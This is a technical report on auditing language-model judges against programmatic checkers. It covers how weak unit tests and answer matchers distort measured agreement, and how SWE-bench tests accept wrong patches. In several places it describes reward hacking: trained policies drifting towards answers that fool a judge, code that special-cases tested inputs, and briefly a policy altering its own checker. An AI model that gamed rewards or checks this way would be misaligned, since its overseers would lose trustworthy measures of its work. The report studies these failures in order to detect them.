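# Weak unit tests and gameable answer checkers as ground truth for auditing language-model judges

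## What it means to audit a language-model judge with checkable tasks

A language-model judge is a language model that decides whether a piece of work is correct or good. The work may be an essay, a computer program, or the record of an AI agent's attempt to book a flight, and very often another language model produced it. Developers use judges in evaluation, where the verdicts add up to a score for comparing models, and in reinforcement learning, where each verdict becomes a reward. The model being trained, called the policy, makes many attempts at each task, and the algorithm adjusts it to make attempts like the well-rewarded ones more likely.

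Judges supply rewards because much useful work has no mechanical test of success. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K2 model in 2025, it gave mathematics and competition programming as typical tasks that a program can verify, and writing a research report as one that a program usually cannot. Somebody has to read the report to judge it, but even a small training run produces tens of thousands of attempts, far more than people can read.

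The judge may be wrong, and its errors are worse in training than in evaluation because training keeps moving the policy towards whatever the judge rewards. A mistake that the judge made on a few answers at the start can become its most common mistake by the end, as the policy produces more of the answers that trigger it. Researchers call this reward hacking, though the policy need not intend it.

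In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on grade-school word problems, with a 3-billion-parameter judge as the only source of reward. The judge received the problem and the proposed solution but no answer key. Over 150 training steps, the judge's acceptance rate on 200 fresh problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy against the answer key fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy dropped to 2%. The same recipe with the answer key as the reward left accuracy at 32%, so the judge, not the training method, caused the drop in accuracy.

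Wang could draw both curves because arithmetic problems have answer keys. In a run on research reports, only the acceptance curve exists, and it looks like success. The audit that this report examines is meant to recover some of the missing curve by giving the judge tasks whose answers a program can check and measuring how often the judge and the program agree. We call the program the checker and the tasks the audit tasks.

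### The procedure

A team that trains a policy on uncheckable work first mixes in checkable audit tasks. These tasks should resemble the rest of the work as closely as possible, because a judge that can grade arithmetic may still grade reports poorly.

The judge then scores the policy's attempts at the audit tasks as it scores everything else, without the reference answer or the checker's result. Leaks are easy to overlook when the judge is scoring an agent's long record of actions, because the environment may have written its own score into the log. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) introduces *RubricForge*, a method for improving judges of agents. To prevent such leaks, RubricForge rewrites each record before judging, so that the judge receives the actions, tool results, error messages and final answer, but not the environment's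 reward or the correct final state.

On the audit tasks, too, the reward has to come from the judge, even though the checker's verdict is the better signal. A policy rewarded by the checker on mathematics and by the judge on reports isn't rewarded on mathematics for habits that fool the judge, so the audit could find no problem with the judge while the reports got worse. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used the right arrangement for this purpose. It computed and logged the answer-key check for every sample but gave it zero weight in the reward. Another option is to keep the audit tasks out of training and have the policy attempt them at intervals, as Wang did with the 200 fresh problems. This can detect only the judge-pleasing habits that carry over from the training tasks to the audit tasks.

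Next comes the comparison. The simplest figure is measured agreement, the share of audit tasks on which judge and checker give the same verdict. It can flatter a bad judge. Suppose the policy attempts 200 audit tasks and the checker passes 160 of the attempts. A judge that accepts everything agrees with the checker 80% of the time. A judge that accepts 150 of the 160 and rejects 20 of the other 40 has read the work with some discrimination, yet its agreement is only 85%. For this reason Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let *a* be the number of attempts that both accept, *d* the number that both reject, *b* the number that only the judge accepts and *c* the number that only the checker accepts. Then

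MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The discriminating judge in the example scores about 0.49, and the judge that accepts everything scores 0 by convention, because the fraction is 0/0.

The team repeats the comparison during training and watches the trend. Small samples make small changes hard to detect. At 85% agreement on 200 tasks, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a three-point drop between measurements may be due to chance.

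When agreement falls, the easiest response is to stop and return to an earlier version of the policy. A more ambitious response is to repair the judge. *RubricForge* collects the cases in which judge and label disagreed, has a model propose a better rubric (the written criteria that the judge applies), keeps the rubric that agrees best with labels on a separate set of cases, and then freezes it. Following a practice from software engineering, *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward against counterexamples before use and accepts a repair only if the reward still handles the cases collected earlier. It also freezes the reward while in use. Freezing matters for the audit as well, because if judge and policy both change between two measurements, nobody can tell which of them caused the change in agreement.

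### How a checker reaches its verdict

For code, the usual checker is a test suite. The policy receives a description of a function to write or a fault to repair, and submits code. The checker runs that code in an isolated environment on inputs the policy has not seen, and compares each output with the expected one. The submission normally passes only if every test passes, and a crash or a timeout counts as a failure. The checker does not examine the code itself and checks its behaviour only on the chosen inputs.

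For mathematics and short factual questions, the checker is an answer matcher. It extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it and compares it with a reference answer. Wang's matcher took the number after four hash signs or, failing that, the last number in the text. Kenton and colleagues took the last answer the policy put in a box. Normalising removes differences that should not count, such as spaces, currency signs or the comma in 1,000. The comparison may require identical strings, allow a small numerical tolerance, or use algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal.

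Agent tasks often use another kind of checker, which compares the final state of the environment with the state a successful agent would have left. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, the agent fails unless the final database exactly matches the expected one.

### Why programs became the fixed point

An audit needs something to measure the judge against. Programs are attractive for this because they cost little to run, need no human annotators, and return the same verdict each time they run on the same answer under the same conditions. Language-model judges are less consistent, so Kenton and colleagues sampled theirs eight times for every attempt and averaged the votes to reduce noise.

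Researchers also thought that programs were hard to game. Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace this belief through the literature in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards. In an earlier survey, Srivastava and Aggarwal argued that checker-based training nearly eliminates reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler. The paper on the PRIME training method called exact matching unhackable.

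Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) are sceptical of many reported gains from checker-based training, but they still prefer checkers to judges as a measure. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, they write, "Where programmatic verifiers exist, they should be preferred." They think judges need stress tests with altered prompts and adversarial inputs before anyone relies on them.

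This is reasonable advice for scoring a policy, since an imperfect checker may still be the best measure available. An audit needs a more reliable checker because it treats the checker's verdict on each item as the truth, so every checker mistake becomes a false statement about the judge. The audit reports measured agreement with the checker, but the team wants to know true accuracy, the share of tasks on which the judge's verdict matches whether the work is correct. The two are equal when the checker is always right.

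### False accepts and false rejects

Both the judge and the checker can pass a wrong solution (a false accept, or false positive) or fail a correct one (a false reject, or false negative).

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. A submission starts its running maximum at zero and replaces it whenever it meets a larger number, so it wrongly returns zero for a list of negative numbers. If every list in the test suite contains a positive number, the submission passes, and the checker has made a false accept. The standard example of a false reject, given by Gupta and Joshi, is a response that ends in "1/2" when the reference is "0.5". The two are equal, but a matcher that compares strings may fail the response.

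Wang gives an example of a judge accepting a wrong answer. The problem asks how many pictures three children drew in total. The policy correctly works out the three counts, 5, 8 and 28, but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepts the solution with a score of 0.82 out of 1. The wrong answers accepted in Wang's runs were typically like this one, with text that reads smoothly and no error until the last line.

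Judges also reject correct work, especially when the work is difficult. In one run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on problems that it mostly failed at the start. The judge falsely rejected 35% of the correct answers to these problems, meaning that it gave them a probability below one half of being right. It falsely accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout the run, so it did not become easier to fool.

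When the checker makes an error, the right repair depends on the source of the error. Sometimes the reference is wrong. If the answer key has 14 where the answer is 41, the matcher fails every correct solution and passes any solution that ends in 14 by mistake. A test suite's expected outputs are also references, and a test can require behaviour that the task description never mentioned. The repair in these cases is to correct the key or the test.

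In other cases the reference is right, but the matcher extracts the wrong number or does not recognise an equivalent form. Wang examined 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the matcher had marked wrong, from runs in which the policy's formatting had drifted, and found the matcher at fault in 17 of them. About 50 steps into one run, the policy almost stopped writing the marker that the matcher looked for first. A checker's error rate can therefore change during training, as a judge's can, and a fall in agreement between them does not show which one has become less accurate.

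The last source is too few tests. Each test is correct and the program compares outputs properly, but wrong code passes because no test reaches the fault, as with the list of negative numbers. More tests are the only cure. (Gupta and Joshi count one further way in, where the policy has enough access to alter the checker or its environment. That is a matter of security more than of measurement.)

### How much of this anyone does

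As a routine safeguard for training on uncheckable work, the audit is still mostly a proposal. Its parts exist separately.

The closest published experiment is by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. An answer checker scored the judge's verdicts throughout but had no influence on the reward. Reward rose during training while the correlation between judge and checker fell steadily, and the policy's accuracy eventually fell too. The team defines reward hacking by that falling correlation. When they added a second player to criticise each solution before the judge ruled, the correlation held up for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. But every task in the experiment was checkable. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics as a stand-in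 for work without labels, and they remark that anyone who had labels would train on them. The audit is meant for cases where some tasks have labels but the most important ones don't, and the experiment does not test whether a warning on labelled tasks holds for unlabelled ones.

Agnihotri and Kapoor also did their zero-weight logging on mathematics alone, with 25,600 labelled samples in each main run. Their result was reassuring, because the judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, with no sign that the policy was learning to inflate the reward.

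Moonshot AI uses checkable tasks to train its K2 model as a judge. When no program can check K2's answers, K2 ranks them itself against written criteria. Kimi describes a loop in which the policy's latest attempts at verifiable tasks keep updating this critic during training, in the hope that learning from mathematics and code will make it judge essays more reliably. *OpenReward* (2025) describes J1, which likewise trains a judge on judging tasks whose correct verdicts are known. This is a sensible use of the labels, but a critic trained to agree with a checker will tend to agree with it even when the checker is wrong, so an audit of the critic needs tasks held back from its training. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that the published accounts of K2, its successor K3 and DeepSeek-V4, all of which rely on model judges, do not report whether the judge's scores are calibrated, that is, whether answers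 scored at 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

Other developers already have what they need for such an audit. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes training with rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and with a judge that compares pairs of responses for tasks without a checkable answer. The team could audit that judge by showing it pairs in which one solution passed the checker and the other failed, and counting how often it preferred the one that passed.

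Where no checker exists, researchers tend to compare the judge with people or a stronger judge. *VeriFine* (2026), which refines its judge between training rounds as the policy exposes new errors, reports a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three frontier models as the reference, and finds that with weak training judges, reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. A panel of models can share the training judge's blind spots, which is a large part of the reason to use a program instead. Some teams train without any such comparison. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports no independent measurements of its judge's reliability yet, and relies on reward for held-out examples. The same judge awards that reward, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge would also score well on those examples.

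## How a wrong checker changes a judge's measured accuracy

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem when evaluating a new diagnostic test. They would like to compare its results with patients' true conditions, but often they only have an older test that also makes mistakes, which they call an imperfect reference standard. The same arithmetic applies to an audit, where the judge is the new test, the checker is the older test, and correct work corresponds to having the illness.

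### A thousand audit tasks

Five numbers describe the audit. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are correct, *a* the checker's false-accept rate (the share of wrong work it passes) and *b* its false-reject rate (the share of correct work it fails). Let *s* be the share of correct work that the judge accepts and *c* the share of wrong work that it rejects. In medicine *s* would be the test's sensitivity, *c* its specificity and *p* the prevalence of the disease. (The letters no longer stand for the counts in the Matthews formula.)

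Suppose that judge and checker err independently given the truth. That is, once we know whether a solution is correct, the checker's verdict on it tells us nothing more about the judge's. Then

agreement = *p*[*s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*b*] + (1 − *p*)[*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*].

In each bracket, the first product covers the items that the judge and the checker both get right, and the second covers the items that both get wrong. The two products count equally towards agreement.

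Take 1,000 tasks with *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.20, *b* = 0.05, *s* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.90. The judge is a good one, and the checker is mediocre at catching wrong work. The expected counts are:

| The work is | The checker | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct (600) | passes it | 541.5 | 28.5 |
| correct (600) | fails it | 28.5 | 1.5 |
| wrong (400) | passes it | 8 | 72 |
| wrong (400) | fails it | 32 | 288 |

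The judge accepts 570 of the 600 correct solutions and rejects 360 of the 400 wrong ones, so its true accuracy is 93.0%. Its measured agreement with the checker is only 83.9%. A team that treats the checker as ground truth will conclude that the judge errs on 161 of the 1,000 tasks, when it actually errs on 70.

The judge is right in about 100 of those 161 disagreements. Most of these are the 72 wrong solutions that the checker passed and the judge rejected. The audit counts each of them as a mistake by the judge, although the team wants a judge to catch such solutions. Both are wrong on 9.5 of the 839 agreements, and the audit counts these as correct judgments.

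In this example, raising the checker's false-accept rate by ten percentage points lowers the judge's agreement with the checker by 3.2 points. Raising the false-reject rate by the same amount lowers agreement by 5.4 points, because there is more correct work than wrong work. The checker's errors also make real changes in the judge's accuracy look smaller. If the judge's rejection rate for wrong work falls from 90% to 80%, its true accuracy falls by 4 points, but agreement falls by only 2.4.

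### A better judge can score worse

A perfect judge would disagree with this checker on the 30 correct solutions and 80 wrong ones that the checker misjudges, so its measured accuracy would be 89.0%. A judge that reproduced the checker's verdicts would have a measured accuracy of 100% and a true accuracy of 89.0%.

So the audit ranks the copier first, the perfect judge second and the 93.0% judge last, although the copier is actually the worst of the three. This matters whenever a team uses agreement with labels to choose between judges or to improve one. *RubricForge*, for example, keeps the rubric that agrees best with its labels. If those labels come from a weak test suite, that rule favours rubrics that miss the same errors as the suite.

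The same problem occurs in medical testing. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration warns that a new test will agree poorly with an imperfect reference if the new test is the better of the two, or if the reference is fairly accurate and the new test is bad. The agency sees no statistical way to tell these cases apart from the comparison alone. A larger sample doesn't help, since it only narrows the error bars around the wrong number. In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2023) adds that a study which assumes a perfect reference can never show that the new test is better, even when it is.

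### Independent errors make the judge look worse

If the errors are independent, at least the direction of the bias is known. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, prove that an imperfect reference then never makes a useful test look better than it is, on either sensitivity or specificity. (A test is useful here if *s* + *c* is greater than 1, so that it does better than guessing.) Let *P* be the share of all work that the checker passes, 0.65 in the example. In the notation used here, their result is

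apparent *s* = *s* − (1 − *p*)*a*(*s* + *c* − 1)/*P*

apparent *c* = *c* − *pb*(*s* + *c* − 1)/(1 − *P*).

The apparent *s* is the share of checker-passed work that the judge accepts, which in the example is 84.5% instead of 95%. The apparent *c* is the share of checker-failed work that the judge rejects, which in the example is 82.7% instead of 90%.

In the formulas, only the checker's false accepts, *a*, distort the apparent *s*. The 650 solutions that the checker passed include 80 wrong ones, and when the judge rightly rejects these, it appears to be rejecting correct solutions. A team with a weak test suite could therefore wrongly conclude that its judge is too strict and loosen the rubric. False rejects make the judge look lenient, because it accepts correct solutions that the checker has failed.

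The bias can be large. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical example in which a test that detects 98% of true cases appears to detect 67.1%. They also caution against general statements about the bias's direction because, depending on which cases the reference gets wrong, the new test can look better than it is or the errors can cancel out.

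### Shared errors can reverse the bias

Subtil and colleagues give the general case by adding a covariance term, which is positive when the new test and the reference tend to return the same result on patients with the same true condition. If the term is large enough, it outweighs the drop in measured accuracy caused by the reference's errors, and the new test appears more accurate than it is.

For overall agreement there is a simpler way to see this, and it needs no assumption about independence. Let *j* be the share of tasks on which the judge is wrong, *e* the share on which the checker is wrong, and *m* the share on which both are. With only two possible verdicts, two wrong verdicts on the same item always match. Judge and checker therefore disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other right, and

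agreement = 1 − *j* − *e* + 2*m*.

The judge's true accuracy is 1 − *j*. Agreement with the checker overstates this accuracy when 2*m* is greater than *e*, meaning the judge repeats more than half of the checker's mistakes.

In the 1,000 tasks, the judge's error rate *j* is 7% and the checker's error rate *e* is 11%, so their agreement is 82% plus twice the percentage of tasks that both get wrong. The judge's true accuracy is 93.0%, but its measured accuracy depends on how often the two err on the same task. It is 82.0% if they never do, 83.9% if their errors are independent, and 96.0% if the checker also gets every one of the judge's mistakes wrong. A perfect judge would measure 89.0%, so a score of 96.0% would be a warning to anyone who knew the checker's error rate. A judge can measure above 89.0% only if the checker shares more than half of the judge's mistakes.

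A worked example in the FDA guidance falls almost exactly on the dividing line. The new test and an imperfect comparison test agree on 211 of 220 patients, but both are wrong on 7 of those 211. They disagree on the other 9 patients, and the new test is right on 8 of them. The comparison test therefore makes 15 errors, and the new test shares 7 of them, just under half. As a result, the number of patients on which the tests agree (211) is just under the new test's number of correct results (212).

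*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) gives an example with 1,000 cases, a classifier that is right 80% of the time and a reference that is right 90% of the time. The classifier's measured accuracy is 74% if its errors are independent of the reference's, and 90% if it repeats all of the reference's errors. A weaker correlation can also inflate the measured figure. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example with a reference that misses half of all infections but raises no false alarms. A test that detects 80% of infections appears to detect 80% if its errors are independent of the reference's, and 96% if the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients.

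A wrong checker can also bias a comparison between two judges. When the judges make similar errors, much of the bias cancels in the difference between their scores. But the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* produced strong bias in the difference when one diagnostic test's errors correlated strongly with the reference test's errors and the other's did not. The same bias can arise when comparing a judge that relies on the same cues as the checker with one that assesses the work independently.

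### Why a judge and a checker might fail together

The simplest reason is that some faults are harder to find than others. Subtil and colleagues mention medical tests that detect severe cases more easily than mild ones, and wrong code varies similarly. A program that crashes on every input will fail every test, and a judge will probably reject it too, but both the tests and the judge may miss a fault that appears only on a single rare input.

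Difficulty alone may do little harm, though. Suppose half of the 400 wrong solutions are blatant, and neither the judge nor the checker accepts any of them. On the subtle half, the checker accepts 40% and the judge 20%, independently, so their overall rates are the same as before. The number of wrong solutions that both accept doubles from 8 to 16, but agreement rises only from 83.9% to 85.5%. The judge still accepts only 16 of the 80 wrong solutions that the checker accepts, far fewer than half.

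The danger is greater when a test and its reference rely on the same evidence. Obradović's example is a rapid COVID-19 test that researchers evaluated against a laboratory PCR test. Both tests use swabs, typically from the same part of the nose or throat. If the virus is absent from that spot in an infected person, PCR will miss the infection and the rapid test will probably miss it too. Obradović says the new test has a "tendency to wrongly agree" if, when the reference errs, it is at least as likely to make the same error as to be right. In the study behind the test's emergency authorisation in the US, the rapid test missed 15.4% of the infections that PCR found. If PCR misses 10% of infections and raises no false alarms, Obradović estimates that the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9% of all infections.

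A judge and a checker can make the same errors if both go by the surface of the work. The earlier function that starts its running maximum at zero fails on lists of negative numbers, but the tests miss this because whoever wrote them thought only of ordinary lists. A judge that considers only ordinary lists when reading the code will accept it for the same reason. The record of an agent's work may also include the output of its own test run. If those tests resemble the checker's and the judge gives credit for passing them, its verdict largely repeats the checker's, and code that special-cases the tested inputs will satisfy both.

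Hiding the checker's result from the judge is necessary but doesn't prevent this. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, review studies of software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of the 44 studies they found, the label was a person's reading of the same image that the software received. The person hadn't seen the software's answer, but if the image doesn't show the lesion, both will miss it. One commercial product detected 92.3% of lesions when the reference was a reading of the same X-rays, and 47.9% when it was a separate three-dimensional scan. The two studies also differed in size and patients, so the reference may explain only part of the gap. Still, Alkhattab and Bokhary conclude that preventing errors of this kind requires a reference drawn from other information, and that blinding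 the readers is not enough.

By that standard a test suite has an advantage over a second reader, because it runs the code and most judges only read it. A judge may even overlook a crash that the tests catch, but notice hard-coded outputs that they pass. Such errors would coincide less often than expected by chance, pushing agreement down towards 82.0% in the example.

The advantage shrinks if a language model wrote the tests or the answer key, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, and a stronger one among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model acting as judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer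 as correct when it would have given the same answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two quite different kinds of judge also err in the same places. It lists literal reading of the instructions and shared training among the possible causes, but its results could not distinguish between them.

None of these studies measures how often a judge repeats a program's errors, so the size of the effect in a checker-based audit is still a guess. It is convenient to assume that the judge's errors are independent of the checker's. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) relies on this assumption to correct judge accuracies for imperfect labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) recognises that calibrating a judge on such labels only compares it with the labeller, and its correction also needs independent errors. An audit cannot confirm the assumption from its own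 results, because they include the judge's and checker's verdicts but not whether each answer is actually correct.

### Three ways to misread a trend

The bias depends on *p*, *a* and *b*, and training can change all three. A team that tracks changes in agreement over time therefore can't assume that the bias is constant and does little harm. The bias can change even if the judge and the checker are frozen, because their error rates depend on the work they receive, and the policy keeps changing that work.

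A drop in agreement with the checker can be a false alarm about the judge. Suppose the policy drifts towards wrong solutions that the tests happen not to catch, and the checker's false-accept rate rises from 0.20 to 0.50. The judge still rejects 90% of wrong work and is still 93.0% accurate, but agreement falls from 83.9% to 74.3%. After a drop of almost ten points, the team may roll back the policy, which could be wise, or make the mistake of rewriting the judge. At a false-accept rate of 0.50, the audit can also no longer measure how well the judge rejects wrong work. If errors are independent, a judge that rejected every wrong solution and a judge that accepted every one would each agree with the checker on half of them.

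Suppose the checker's false-accept rate again rises to 0.50, but the judge comes to accept exactly the same wrong solutions as the checker. The judge now passes 200 of the 400 wrong solutions instead of 40, so its true accuracy falls from 93.0% to 77.0%, but its agreement with the checker rises to 94.3%. Agreement would be 94.3% however many wrong solutions the two accepted, as long as they accepted the same ones.

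The audit most needs to catch wrong answers that both the judge and the tests accept, and training a policy on the judge's reward could plausibly produce them. If the features that raise the judge's score also help answers pass the tests, the policy will learn to produce such answers, and the judge's measured accuracy will rise while its actual accuracy falls.

If the policy improves so that 80% of its attempts are correct instead of 60%, agreement rises from 83.9% to 87.2%, even though the judge's error rates on correct and wrong work stay the same. The judge's true accuracy rises by only one point, to 94.0%, because it is slightly more accurate on correct work. Most of the rise in agreement comes from the checker, which also makes fewer mistakes on correct work, now a larger share of the attempts.

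Measured agreement can therefore hold steady while the judge gets worse, if the policy is improving. With 80% of attempts correct, agreement would stay at exactly 83.9% if the share of wrong attempts the judge rejects fell from 90% to 62.5%, almost quadrupling its false-accept rate.

A more sophisticated measure than agreement doesn't solve the problem. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Kenton and colleagues used to detect reward hacking, goes wrong in the same directions:

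| | True accuracy | Measured agreement | MCC with the truth | MCC with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 93.0% | 83.9% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| False alarm | 93.0% | 74.3% | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Hidden decay | 77.0% | 94.3% | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Change of mix | 94.0% | 87.2% | 0.82 | 0.62 |

Foody describes a classifier no more accurate than a coin toss, so its true Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is zero. Its measured MCC reached 0.65 when the reference had 30% error and the classifier shared the reference's errors.

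*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of *s* and *c* because, unlike plain accuracy, it does not depend on the mix of correct and wrong work. This holds when the labels are correct, and in the example the average stays at 92.5% when the mix changes. But when the same judge is measured against the checker, the same change lowers the average from 83.6% to 81.9% and raises plain agreement by more than three points.

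The FDA recommends reporting the two rates separately and discourages using overall agreement alone. In one of its examples, two tests each agree with the comparison test on 96.5% of patients, but one agrees with 67.8% of the comparison test's positive results and the other with 97.6%. Reporting the rates separately is good practice for an audit too, but it would not expose the hidden decay, in which the judge's apparent acceptance of correct work rises from 84.5% to 96.3% and its apparent rejection of wrong work from 82.7% to 87.6%. The share of work that the checker passes climbs from 65% to 77%, which a team would ordinarily take as a sign that the policy was learning.

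## Coding benchmarks whose tests accept incorrect code

This arithmetic requires a value for *a*, the share of wrong work that a team's checker passes. Most of the evidence about *a* comes from coding benchmarks, where researchers can often resolve doubts about a solution by writing and running another test.

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, was one of the most popular measures of a model's coding ability when Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) examined it in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* It averaged fewer than ten tests per problem. One problem asks for the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted them and then converted the result to a Python set, which does not preserve order. The function still passed because its output happened to be in the right order on the benchmark's few small inputs.

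Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus to find incorrect code that benchmark tests accept. For each problem, ChatGPT proposes about 30 difficult inputs, and the tool then makes small random changes to them, such as adding one to a number or dropping an item from a list. A reference solution provides the expected outputs. The enlarged benchmark had 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as before. Nearly all 26 models scored lower on it. The largest drops were 19.3–28.9% of the original score, depending on how many attempts at each problem were allowed. GPT-4 fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT overtook it, so the weak tests had inflated some models' scores more than others.

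The choice of tests mattered more than their number. GPT-4 scored 78.0% with only 16 well-chosen tests per problem, and the most useful tests were those that other models' incorrect code had failed. Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the benchmark's reference solutions, including a date-checking function that rejected 31 December.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each HumanEval problem asks for a single self-contained function. Agents now work on whole projects, and the best-known benchmark for that is SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a user's bug report or change request) that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, then submits a patch, or set of edits. The developers' own patch serves as the reference. OpenAI paid 93 software developers to screen the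 tasks and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries on its leaderboard by September 2025, more than half of them from companies.

The checker uses tests from the pull request in which the developers resolved the issue. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix, and are meant to show that a patch resolves the issue. Others pass both before and after the fix, and are meant to show that a patch hasn't broken anything. An agent's patch counts as correct if it passes every test in both groups.

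The developers wrote the new tests to confirm a fix they already had. They tested the places where their own solution might go wrong, but an agent that solves the problem another way may go wrong somewhere else. SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so the project's other test files never run, even if they cover code that the agent has altered (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*).

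### A wrong patch that passes

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. Its PolyFit function fits a curve to a set of points. The issue is a request for PolyFit to handle missing values, which means ignoring any point that lacks an *x* or *y* value.

An agent from IBM submitted a patch that deletes the missing values from the list of *x* values and, separately, from the list of *y* values. If the two lists then differ in length, it raises an error. With five points, the patch behaves like this:

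| Missing values | *x* values left | *y* values left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* and *y* of point 3 | 4 | 4 | correct curve |
| *x* of point 3 | 4 | 5 | error |
| *x* of point 2, *y* of point 4 | 4 | 4 | wrong curve, no error |

In the benchmark's test, both values are missing from the same points, as in the first row, so the patch passes. Yu and colleagues added the case in the second row, which exposes the fault. The third row follows from the same code and is worse. The patch pairs the *x* of point 3 with the *y* of point 2, and the *x* of point 4 with the *y* of point 3, then draws a curve through these points, which are not in the data, without warning the user.

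### Searching for what the tests miss

The extra PolyFit test came from UTBoost's test generator, which uses GPT-4o. The model reads the issue, the existing tests and the project layout, picks the lines where a new test belongs, and writes one. When an agent's patch and the reference behaved differently on the new test, two of the researchers examined the case. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, 26 of them in Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench that overlaps with Verified. On the 26 Verified tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests were wrong. On the 23 Lite tasks, 170 of 599 were wrong.

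UTBoost also reports a fault in the program that reads the test log, rather than in the tests. The program could not handle a result that ran over two lines, which let 79 wrong patches through on Verified and 64 on Lite.

Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's existing test files on the 877 patches with which three agents had passed SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed. The team then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the reference, and found that 260 of the 877 behaved differently from it in some way.

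A difference is not necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Applying the 22-in-77 rate to all 260 gives about 74 wrong patches. They added the 23 that only the projects' own tests had caught, and estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches are wrong. This estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. If all 51 were wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

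*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a later tool that searches much more thoroughly for gaps in the tests, and distinguishes two kinds. In a coverage gap, the tests never run some of the code that the patch affects. To find that code, the tool uses program slicing, which traces the lines that the changed lines depend on and the lines that depend on them. GPT-5 then writes tests that run the code that the existing tests skipped.

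A semantic gap occurs when tests run the right lines but don't check their results closely enough. To close these gaps, SWE-ABS has a language model write plausible but wrong variants of the reference patch. If a wrong variant passes all the existing tests, the model writes another test to reject it. Three language models vote on whether each variant is wrong or a different correct solution, and if the tests have rejected a correct one, the model loosens them.

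The new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch on 251 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The first round of generated tests accounted for 190 of these tasks, slicing added 8, and the wrong variants added 53. Of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, the tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it fifth, and all 30 agents changed rank. Scores fell by a similar amount on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, so harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests.

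These rejections are valid only if the new tests are fair. The SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that demanded details specific to the reference patch. They corrected these tests before computing the results above. They also examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Some cases are still debatable. In one, the patch has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. Twenty-five patches fail if the password is a number. The reference patch handles numbers, but the issue, as the team summarises it, does not mention them.

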